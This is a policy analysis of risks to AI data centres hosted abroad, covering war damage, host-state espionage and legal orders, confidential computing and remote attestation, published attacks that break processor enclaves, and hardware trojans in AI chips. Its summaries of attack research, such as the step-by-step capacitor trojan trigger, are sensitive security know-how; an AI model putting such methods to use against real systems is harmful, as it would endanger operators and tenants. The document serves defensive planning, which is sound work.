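When capacity is concentrated at a few sites, a small attack can do great damage. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi oil-processing plants disrupted nearly half of the country's production. CSIS cited this precedent before the war reached the Gulf's data centres. The UAE's reported plan to disperse its campus would reduce the danger, but by less than a simple calculation suggests.

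Suppose each site has a 10% chance of being knocked out each year. One 1,000-megawatt site and five 200-megawatt sites then have the same expected yearly loss of 100 megawatts, or 10% of the total. If the sites fail independently, splitting the capacity cuts the yearly chance of losing all of it from 10% to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but raises the chance of losing at least some of it from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

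The possibility of war means that the sites' risks are not independent, because one decision by an enemy government raises the danger at every site at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of war each year, and that each site has a 55% chance of being knocked out in a war year and a 5% chance in a peaceful one. Each site's overall risk is still 10%, since 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. But the chance of losing all five is now about 0.1 × 0.55⁵, or 0.5%, which is 500 times what it would be if the risks were independent.

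| Chance or loss in one year | One 1 GW site | Five 200 MW sites, independent | Five 200 MW sites, shared war risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| At least one site lost | 10% | 41% | 30% |
| Everything lost | 10% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

These probabilities are invented. Even 0.5% may be too low, because the calculation treats the five sites as independent once war has begun, although they may share a power grid, cables and air defences.

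Whether dispersal helps in a war depends on how much capacity must survive. With the figures above, a government that needs only 200 megawatts in wartime has a 95% chance of keeping it with five sites and a 45% chance with one. If it needs 600 megawatts, at least three of the five sites must survive, and the chance of that is 41%, slightly lower than the 45% with one site. Dispersal therefore suits a government that has decided in advance which work to drop in wartime.

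Spreading computing across several sites also suits inference better than training. Five separate clusters can serve users about as well as one large cluster, but splitting a large training run between sites requires very fast links or methods in which the chips exchange results less often.

Amazon's experience shows how closely failures can be linked. In Bahrain the damage spread across several availability zones and exceeded what the company had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Drones damaged sites in Bahrain and the UAE at almost the same time, so a customer using one country as the backup for the other could have lost both.

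Customers with copies farther away did better. Amazon said that most had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers who waited until the region had failed could neither move their work out of Bahrain nor back it up from there, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status log from MongoDB, a database company that runs on Amazon's cloud.

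A tenant may get little warning. One strike on Amazon in Bahrain came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. A day is enough to send a model's weights abroad over a working cable, but probably not enough to find tens of thousands of free chips to run the model on. A tenant that cannot tolerate a long outage needs to reserve that capacity beforehand, somewhere the same war is unlikely to reach.

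## Judging what the host state can see, take or compel

A host government already controls the police, the courts and the cables around a data centre. It doesn't need missiles or drones to reach the site, as an outside enemy would, and it can gain from the site without damaging it. Brookings researchers list theft of model weights and covert access among the dangers for frontier sites abroad. Covert access would let someone watch or alter an AI system without the tenant knowing. A relying state has to judge each threat separately, because a defence against one may do nothing against another.

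### Staff, machines and cables

A host state can often get information most easily through someone who already works at the company. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi agents inside Twitter stole sensitive information from it. The Carnegie Endowment cites the case in its survey of the American debate, as part of the argument for keeping frontier AI among close allies, one of three positions it describes. Supporters of this position say a state could run such an operation even more easily on its own soil.

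The Twitter case is weaker evidence about location than it seems, because Saudi Arabia hosted nothing and the two employees it recruited worked in California. But a host has extra power over the people at a site. It can cancel a technician's visa, threaten relatives who live nearby, and decide whether to prosecute a spy. An American jury convicted one of the Twitter agents, but the other, an engineer who had looked up thousands of accounts, escaped to Saudi Arabia.

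Physical access is hard to police at a large site, where technicians replace broken parts every day and opening a server looks routine. A thief would learn little from a stolen AI chip, because its memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Storage drives keep the weights without power, so the tenant should encrypt the weights and store the keys elsewhere.

The host can also tap the cables that leave the site. Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a paper from Microsoft, showed that these patterns could reveal whether someone was asking a chatbot about a chosen topic, and several providers have since disguised the length of their replies. The host can also store encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it years later, which is a reason to use quantum-resistant encryption for anything that must stay secret that long.

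The size of a frontier model makes its weights harder to steal. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and that moving them out unnoticed is difficult. A device that caps outgoing data makes theft harder still. At ten megabits per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take 18 days, yet the same connection could carry about 200 answers of a thousand words each every second.

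A training site cannot use such a low cap on every line, because the 14-terabyte checkpoint it should send home each day would take 130 days to transfer. For backups, the developer needs a separate fast line that connects only to a single address. It can encrypt each backup so that only the home site can decrypt it, which keeps a thief who diverts the copy from reading it.

### RAND's five security levels

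RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, logs of all sensitive access |
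| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, hardware caps on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on an isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

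SL4 and SL5 differ in the attacker's priorities as well as skill. RAND's SL4 attackers can mount more than 100 operations of that kind a year, while SL5 covers the handful that a leading state cares about most. A new frontier model could well be the target of one. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore based on informed judgements that nobody has tested against a real attack of that kind.

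RAND wrote its security levels for AI companies and the measures they can take themselves. A host government can also change the law or send soldiers, so a high security level at a foreign site protects against only some of what that government could do.

### How far companies and standards bodies have got

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its own August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

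Anthropic has also recommended a higher security standard than it meets. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

Official standards are at an early stage. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It covers the computing equipment and software but leaves the perimeter, building, staff and supply chain to a related project. A host government can reach those parts of a site most easily, so a foreign operator could follow the draft closely and still leave them exposed. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on proposed requirements for SL5 (NIST, 2026).

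A buyer cannot wait for all of this before choosing a building. Thick walls, separate networks and shielding against stray radio signals are expensive to add later. If a government may want SL4 or SL5 at a foreign site in 2029, it needs to raise this with the developer before construction starts.

### What visitors saw at a G42 site

In October 2024, American researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft in the UAE. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, written by four of them, reported that the security controls appeared to match normal American commercial practice. G42 said it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a NIST catalogue, in addition to the conditions of its American export licences.

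The visitors could not fully verify these claims, because the strength of a control depends on technical details that a tour doesn't show. The Emirati government paid for some of the delegation's travel, though CSIS says it had no influence on the paper. The paper also warns that commercial controls, including those at American sites, mainly address privacy and cybercrime and might not withstand a full attack by a state.

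Co-author Georgia Adamson told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the controls were strong in many ways and that many of these data centres barred Chinese nationals from entering. She was less sure that the US Commerce Department had the capacity to keep checking them.

Barring Chinese visitors addresses Washington's main worry about the Gulf, but it does not keep out the Emirati government, whose national security adviser chairs G42. CSIS cites reporting by Wired that the Emirati state and a company called DarkMatter carried out covert hacking and surveillance for years. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after 2019. This history is not evidence that G42 would steal from a tenant, but it does mean that the host has experience of such operations and that a tenant should not rely on G42's staff to guard against them.

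### How confidential computing and remote attestation work

Ordinary encryption protects data on a drive or a cable, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator with full control of the machine could normally copy it then. Confidential computing prevents this with chip features that keep data and code unreadable even to whoever runs the machine. The main processor encrypts everything it writes to a protected part of memory. Nvidia's H100 AI chip puts a hardware barrier around its own memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor.

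The tenant still needs to know that the distant machine really has these protections switched on. Remote attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and software, is meant to provide that assurance:

1. The chipmaker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single line of code changes the fingerprint.
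3. The tenant sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the random number and the fingerprint. An old report would have the wrong number, so nobody can reuse one.
5. The tenant checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against the version it approved.
6. If both match, the tenant sends the key that decrypts the weights, through a channel that ends inside the protected memory.

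The operator supplies the building and the power but never holds that key. Companies are now trying to make this procedure a common standard. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such standard from the company OPAQUE, though the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

The same technology can protect either side of a hosting deal. An American developer can use it to hide model weights from an Emirati host, and an Emirati hospital can use it to hide records from an American cloud company. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends offering it to foreign buyers who worry about sovereignty.

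Confidential computing has limits even when it works perfectly. The operator can still switch the machine off. A matching fingerprint shows that the approved software is running, but that software may have flaws. The tenant also has to trust the chipmaker that issues the certificates, usually Intel, AMD or Nvidia, so a European ministry would still depend on American companies.

### Physical attacks on the protections

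In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks that used a small device placed between a processor and its memory. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium built the *Battering RAM* device for about $50. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University spent less than $1,000 on equipment for each of the other two attacks, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*. They developed *TEE.fail* with the company Synkhronix.

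| Attack | Protection broken | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 (older servers) | Read protected data on Intel machines and defeated attestation on AMD ones |
| *WireTap* | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Extracted an attestation key |
| *TEE.fail* | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 (current servers) | Extracted attestation keys and undermined Nvidia's attestation |

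SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. *TEE.fail* did not extract keys from Nvidia's chips, but it showed that an attacker with keys from the Intel or AMD processor could make an unprotected AI job look protected. A tenant who followed the six steps above might then send the key to its weights to the attacker.

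Intel and AMD replied that these features were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said that physical security at the data centre reduces the risk. These replies are reasonable for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts, but they offer little reassurance to a tenant worried about the host government, which could get the necessary access through a technician or a police search.

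In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA centre described *StackWarp*, a flaw that let someone with control of an AMD server tamper with protected virtual machines using only software. AMD issued patches. The physical attacks are harder to fix, because preventing them would probably require new hardware that encrypts memory differently.

Confidential computing is still worth having abroad. It blocks remote hackers and dishonest administrators, who are more likely to attack than a host government, and it forces the host to get physical access to the machines. The tenant can make that riskier with its own guards, cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. It can also record the identity of every chip at installation and refuse to send keys to any other. This would stop an attacker from using keys taken from a chip elsewhere, but not keys taken from a registered one.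 Attestation also does not prove where a chip is, which requires separate checks.

### Legal orders

Brookings notes that host governments may also have powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, for example, lets ministers order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data, and forbids the company to reveal the order. After Britain reportedly used this power against Apple's encrypted cloud backups in early 2025, Apple withdrew the feature from British users.

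Europeans have a similar worry about the United States. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers that receive a valid order to produce data they control, wherever they store it. EU privacy law restricts such transfers unless an international agreement or another legal ground allows them, so a company may have to break one law to obey the other. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that this had not happened.

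G42 told CSIS that its software encrypts all customer data on Microsoft's cloud in the UAE, so a foreign government could obtain the data under the CLOUD Act but could not read it. This holds if Microsoft cannot access or obtain the keys. A buyer should ask who holds the keys, who can reset them, and which country's courts have authority over those people.

Attestation can help against a secret order to change the software. The changed version would have a different fingerprint, so the tenant's key server would not release the key. This protection fails if the tenant approves every update from the operator without inspecting it, as a customer with few engineers might have to do.

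### Data embassies and seizure

The digital embassies proposed in the Gulf have a European precedent. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first data embassy, a store of state data abroad with legal protection similar to a diplomatic mission's. They needed a special treaty because ordinary diplomatic law was not written to cover server rooms. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases on its own equipment in a Luxembourg state data centre, and Luxembourg may not enter that space without Estonian permission.

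Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies a foreign customer's home law to data stored in Bahraini data centres. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments use data centres in the kingdom under their own laws.

Such promises give the operator a legal reason to refuse routine demands from local police or courts, but they are much less reliable in a crisis. Iran did not protect the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and a judgment from the International Court of Justice did not free the hostages. In 2024 Ecuadorean police stormed Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president. Mexico broke off relations, but Ecuador kept the prisoner. A host that values a data centre highly enough may accept similar consequences.

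The host's political system also matters. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can override legislation overnight if they need to. A treaty is harder to discard than a domestic law because another government can retaliate. But even a host that fully complies with a treaty could shut down the site by cutting off its power.

Estonia's arrangement has better prospects because Luxembourg is an ally with little use for the data and Estonia still has the originals at home. The wording of the arrangement has little to do with it. A stored backup can also stay encrypted throughout. An AI developer that trains a new model in the Gulf would have its most valuable copy there, and the chips must decrypt the weights to use them. A data embassy for AI therefore needs stronger physical protection than one for backups.

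As part of its case for control, the Carnegie survey also suggests that a host might seize data centres outright if its officials believed a major AI breakthrough was imminent, and cites Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a possible parallel. The canal went on earning money under Egyptian management, but a seized AI site would be harder to keep useful. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argues that nationalising data centres and pooling their chips would not be straightforward. It also notes that AI chips need replacing after three to five years, and a host that had seized American property would struggle to buy more.

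Weights don't wear out in the same way, so the tenant's priority in a seizure is to make them unreadable. It could set the site to erase its keys unless headquarters renews them every hour. But a cable cut would then shut down a healthy site, including services for local users. A longer interval reduces that danger but gives an intruder more time.

### When a foreign site may be safer than one at home

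People who favour building abroad can reply that a badly guarded American site may be easier to steal from than a well-guarded one in the Gulf, and recent incidents support them. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from a small Indian firm had broken into OpenAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April, though using a model is less serious than copying its weights.

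These incidents involved the companies' own systems and suppliers, which are equally exposed wherever the chips are. Moving a model to a secure data centre in Abu Dhabi would not help if a hacker could still reach it through an engineer's account in San Francisco. Some copying doesn't require a break-in. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were using distillation, training one model on another's answers.

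Suppose hackers and insiders have a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from a home site and a 4% chance at a better-guarded foreign one. The foreign site is then safer as long as the host state's own chance of stealing them stays below about 6%. But this assumes that no copy stays at the home site. If the developer keeps copies in both places and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.90 × 0.96, or 13.6%, even if the host never tries to steal the weights.

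Domestic and foreign sites also differ in who can help defend them. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA as foreign spies target AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility. At home, the government can vet staff and warn a company about spies without revealing the company's weaknesses to a foreign state. At a foreign site, much of that work falls to the host's security services, and a company that asks them for help has to show them how its defences work.

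## Checking foreign-made chips for tampering

Guards and encryption at a data centre offer little protection if someone altered the chips before they arrived. American sites share this risk with foreign ones, because both run on chips made mostly in Taiwan. A hardware trojan is a hidden, harmful change made during a chip's design or manufacture. Researchers have shown that trojans can work and be very hard to find, though there is no publicly confirmed case in a chip from a leading factory.

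### Where someone could alter a chip

In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of threats to custom chips, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The catalogue's 18 categories of compromise cover every stage from the first list of requirements to delivery. The table gives examples for an AI chip, including firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or server.

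| Stage | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Design | Hide a circuit in a block licensed from another company, or corrupt the design software |
| Transfer to the fab | Edit the layout files on the way |
| Fab | Add, swap or weaken tiny parts of the circuit |
| Test | Copy secret keys as the maker loads them |
| Packaging | Add or substitute a chip inside the package |
| Shipping | Swap finished parts or install altered firmware |
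| Use | Send a malicious firmware update |

A trojan that leaked a chip's attestation key would defeat remote attestation. A kill switch could stop chips on command, which would do the most harm in a war. Other trojans could give an ordinary program full control of a machine or make its encryption keys guessable.

Secretly steering a model's answers would be harder. An AI chip multiplies long lists of unlabelled numbers, and an attacker must design the trojan before anyone knows which models the chip will run. The attacker would probably do better to use the trojan to gain control of the machine and then change the model with ordinary software.

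### What researchers have built and detected

Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to make transistors work. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues presented a way to change the dopants in existing transistors so that parts of a circuit always give the same output, and they extended it in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014). The method adds no circuits, and the wiring looks correct. They tried it on Intel's design for the random-number generator in its Ivy Bridge processors (Threatpost, *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*). In one version, the generator's 128-bit numbers still looked random, but an attacker could guess one by trying only about four billion (2³²) possibilities. The researchers worked with designs and did not manufacture the altered chips.

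Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, did manufacture theirs. They added a trojan to a simple processor with a capacitor, a tiny store of charge, as its trigger:

1. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches on and off.
2. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the charge leaks away.
3. The attacker's program switches it quickly, and the capacitor fills after roughly 7 to 14 switches.
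4. The full capacitor flips the bit that records whether a program has ordinary or full privileges.

The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary programs never set it off. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. To trigger it, an attacker must run a program on the altered chip, but in a public cloud that may require only renting a server.

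*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a German-led study published in 2023 by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested how well inspectors could find such changes. The team ground down four chips from the back, photographed them with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. One group of researchers had secretly made ten changes to the cells in each design, the small standard blocks that designers build circuits from, and another group looked for the mismatches. They altered the designs because they could not alter finished chips.

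| Manufacturing process | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The 517 false alarms are few for 3.4 million cells, and an analyst could check each one by eye. The three misses are more worrying because all were on the chip with the smallest features. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers hoped that cleaner images and better software would solve this.

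They were partly right. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared the same images again using a better method and found every change. But they also found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that do different things and look identical in the images. In many of the most similar pairs in that library, one cell passes a signal on and the other reverses it. The researchers swapped only two cells in the design of a small processor and made it treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture this processor, and its fault would show as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden. A trojan with a hidden trigger would need more changes.

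A sharper microscope may therefore not be enough. A designer can avoid using cells that look like other cells, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to make the chip only slightly larger or slower. A government that buys finished chips would have to persuade the designer to avoid those cells.

### How far these tests are from today's AI chips

TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres in 2011, and Nvidia's recent AI chips use processes sold as 4 and 3 nanometres. Those names are marketing labels, so transistor density gives a better comparison. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre graphics chip had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, and its H100 AI chip has about 98 million.

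AI chips are also much larger than the test chips. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would take about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to cover the roughly 800 square millimetres of an H100. The H100's smaller features would also need finer images, which take longer.

Research has narrowed this gap only a little. Dorschel and colleagues improved the analysis but still used the 2023 images. X-rays can show a chip's interior without the chip being ground down, and in 2024 a team led from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used them to resolve four-nanometre details in a commercial 7-nanometre chip. But the team imaged only a tiny sample and needed a beam from a particle accelerator. Some newer processes may make inspection harder. Intel's 18A process puts power wiring on the back of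 the chip, the side that Puschner and colleagues photographed, so an inspector would have to remove that wiring first.

### How many chips to check

Imaging with an electron microscope destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If 1% of the chips in a very large delivery are altered, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at *n* = 299. The buyer therefore needs about 300 perfectly reliable checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the altered share, so an altered share of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

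A careful attacker would alter fewer chips. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could run about 70,000 chips. If someone had altered seven of them, an inspector would have to check about 24,000, a third of the total, to have the same confidence. Seven altered chips would not be enough to shut down the site, but they might give a spy access.

The buyer should also choose the sample after delivery, because a dishonest supplier could make sure that any chips it picked itself were clean.

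Large samples matter less if the attacker altered the masks, the stencils from which a fab prints every chip of a design. Every chip would then carry the change, and a perfect check of one chip would find it. Large samples are more useful against someone who alters selected chips during packaging or shipping.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that checks are perfect. At 28 nanometres, the 2023 team found only three of the six cells that its colleagues had replaced. If dust or blurred images caused such misses at random, the inspector could compensate by checking about 600 chips instead of 300. But if an altered cell looks the same as the original, it will do so on every chip, and checking more chips won't help.

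At the 2023 team's speed, one microscope would take about 1,000 years to fully image 300 AI chips. It would be more realistic to inspect only the small areas that store keys or check privileges, as Yang and colleagues suggest.

### Checks that leave the chip intact

An electrical fingerprint records a chip's power use, heat and timing, which the buyer can compare with those of a clean chip. This is cheap enough to do for every chip and can expose a large trojan, but small ones are harder to detect. In simulation, the trigger that Yang and colleagues built used at most half a microwatt, while ordinary programs on the same processor used more than 30,000 times as much. The buyer also needs a clean chip for comparison, and there won't be one if the fab altered every chip. Becker (2013) asked in a conference talk where a clean chip would come from.

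Split manufacturing is meant to prevent tampering by having an untrusted fab make the transistors and a trusted one add some of the wiring, so that the untrusted fab cannot easily tell what each part does. Yang and colleagues cite research that reconstructed up to 96% of the missing wires. They thought splitting at the lowest wiring layer might stop their own attack, but nobody had yet made a chip that showed this was practical. Splitting there would also require a trusted fab able to work at very fine scales, and a country that had one would depend less on foreign fabs anyway.

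A buyer can also run the same calculation on chips from different makers and compare the answers. This can catch wrong results whatever their cause, but not a trojan that copies cryptographic keys without changing the results. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow small discrepancies, and an attacker could introduce errors small enough to pass.

Rerunning every task would double the computing bill. Rerunning a random 1% of tasks costs far less and gives a 95% chance of catching a faulty chip by the time it has produced about 300 wrong results. That many errors may be acceptable for a translation service but not for a system that selects military targets.

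Nvidia, AMD and Google design different AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, so comparing results from their chips protects much less against a corrupt fab than against a corrupt designer. For encryption keys, a cheaper safeguard is to combine random numbers from two independent sources, because the result stays unpredictable as long as one source is sound.

### The Trusted Foundry programme

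The Pentagon traditionally guarded against tampering by controlling who made its chips. In 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry programme with the NSA and signed a ten-year contract that made IBM its only secure chipmaker, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). The programme later began to accredit companies that design, package and test chips. By September 2023 it had 83 accredited suppliers, including 16 foundries, according to a count given at a defence industry conference (Chesebrough, 2023).

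The programme depended on a commercial industry that it could not control. In 2015 IBM sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was Mubadala, an Emirati state fund. The American government approved the sale and moved the contract to GlobalFoundries' US arm. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometres, and the Pentagon lost its guaranteed access to the most advanced chips.

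The Pentagon could not easily build a replacement. It needs many kinds of chip in small numbers, and the National Academies concluded in 2024 that advanced fabs cost too much for it or its suppliers to keep one for that purpose. The trusted-supplier rule applied only to chips custom-made for military use, as the Department of Defense (2012) defined them, so it did not cover a standard AI chip bought from Nvidia.

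The Pentagon now combines several approaches. GlobalFoundries has a ten-year contract from 2023 for chips at 12 nanometres and above. In 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme for advanced chips. In July 2026 Intel announced that it had completed an earlier programme, RAMP-C (Intel, 2026), which had paid Nvidia and others to run test chips on Intel's 18A process (James, 2026, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*). Running test chips is still far short of supplying AI processors. The Pentagon also invited other US foundries to bid for a share of contracts worth up to $500 million (Jamison, 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*).

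The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) now lets the department's agencies use "evidence-based assurance", such as test results and a chip's security features, as well as accredited suppliers. The DoD Inspector General (2022) found that officials working on an earlier version of this approach had missed a January 2021 deadline and were still writing the standards.

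The NSA's 2026 guidance adds practical detail but fits AI chips poorly. The chip-technology company Rambus notes that the guidance leaves out firmware and mainly covers packages with a single chip, whereas AI packages hold several.

Making chips in the United States would let the government vet staff and inspect the factory more easily. But the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies (2024) warns that American manufacture alone cannot ensure that chips are free of tampering, and a bribed engineer in Arizona could make the same changes to a chip as one in Taiwan.

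### Why firmware is the easier route

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. The alleged tampering involved server assembly, not a chip fab. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

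The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because few people look for trojans and the best ones are hard to detect. If a planner starts with a 5% estimate that some leading AI chip carries a trojan, and assumes a 10% chance that outsiders would have found and reported it, the lack of reports lowers the estimate only to 4.5%.

The difficulty and risk of tampering are a better reason to expect few trojans from fabs. An attacker there needs access to closely guarded files or machines, months pass before the chips reach a customer, and the attacker cannot correct a mistake afterwards. TSMC would risk its whole business if customers discovered it had taken part, so a spy inside the company is a more plausible culprit than its management.

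Firmware is easier to alter than the chip itself, and there are public cases of tampering. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the NSA intercepting network equipment in transit and installing implants. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described malware that rewrote hard drive firmware. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in widely used firmware for managing servers remotely. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can reach machines already in use and remove the evidence later.

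Defenders can check firmware more easily than the chips themselves. They can compare its fingerprint with that of an approved version, reinstall it from a clean copy and keep the servers' management controls off the public internet. These steps can fail if someone steals the maker's signing key or the maker itself sends a malicious update, so a buyer should test updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere.

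Yang and colleagues argue that better software security pushes attackers towards lower layers of the machine, so trojans may become more attractive as firmware gets harder to attack. For now, a government with a limited budget should check firmware and deliveries first. It can reserve partial imaging for chips that will handle its most secret work.

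## Setting legal conditions on chips and data centres abroad

American officials can decide whether the owner of a data centre in Abu Dhabi may receive advanced chips, and on what terms, though they have no authority to inspect the site or give orders to its staff. Washington has used its control over chips to influence how foreign operators protect their equipment, which tenants they accept and what they report. It has changed the terms several times since 2024, so anyone relying on them needs to know which version is in force.

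### How export rules reach a foreign site

US export law applies to chips regardless of where the data centre is. It covers chips made in the United States and many that foreign fabs make with American software or equipment, including the AI chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia. A seller may need an export licence (government permission to send a controlled item) because of where the chip is going, who will receive it or how they will use it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences and can attach conditions, such as guards, customer checks or regular reports.

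The law also covers what happens to a chip later. Sending it from one foreign country to another counts as a "reexport", and changing its user or use within a country counts as a "transfer". An owner can therefore need a licence even if the chip doesn't move.

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close allies such as Britain, Germany and Japan, while group D:5 contains countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia.

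If a foreign company breaks its conditions, BIS can refuse it further chips or put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. This threat is weaker once a site has all the chips it needs, unless the company plans to expand or will soon have to replace old chips. BIS also has to find out about the breach, which a legal condition doesn't guarantee.

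Until November 2026, the rules had a large gap. Exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed. But BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian firm.

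### Approving data centres in advance

By 2024, sellers needed American approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and many other countries. A rule that took effect that October offered a quicker route. Data centres in specified countries could apply to become "validated end-users", and exporters could then ship to them under one general authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

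To qualify, an operator had to meet strict physical security and cybersecurity standards, tell American officials about its owners and customers, and agree to visits from those officials. BIS wanted to reduce paperwork for honest buyers without giving up control over chips that have military uses. In its Federal Register notice, BIS mentioned electronic warfare, signals intelligence and mass surveillance.

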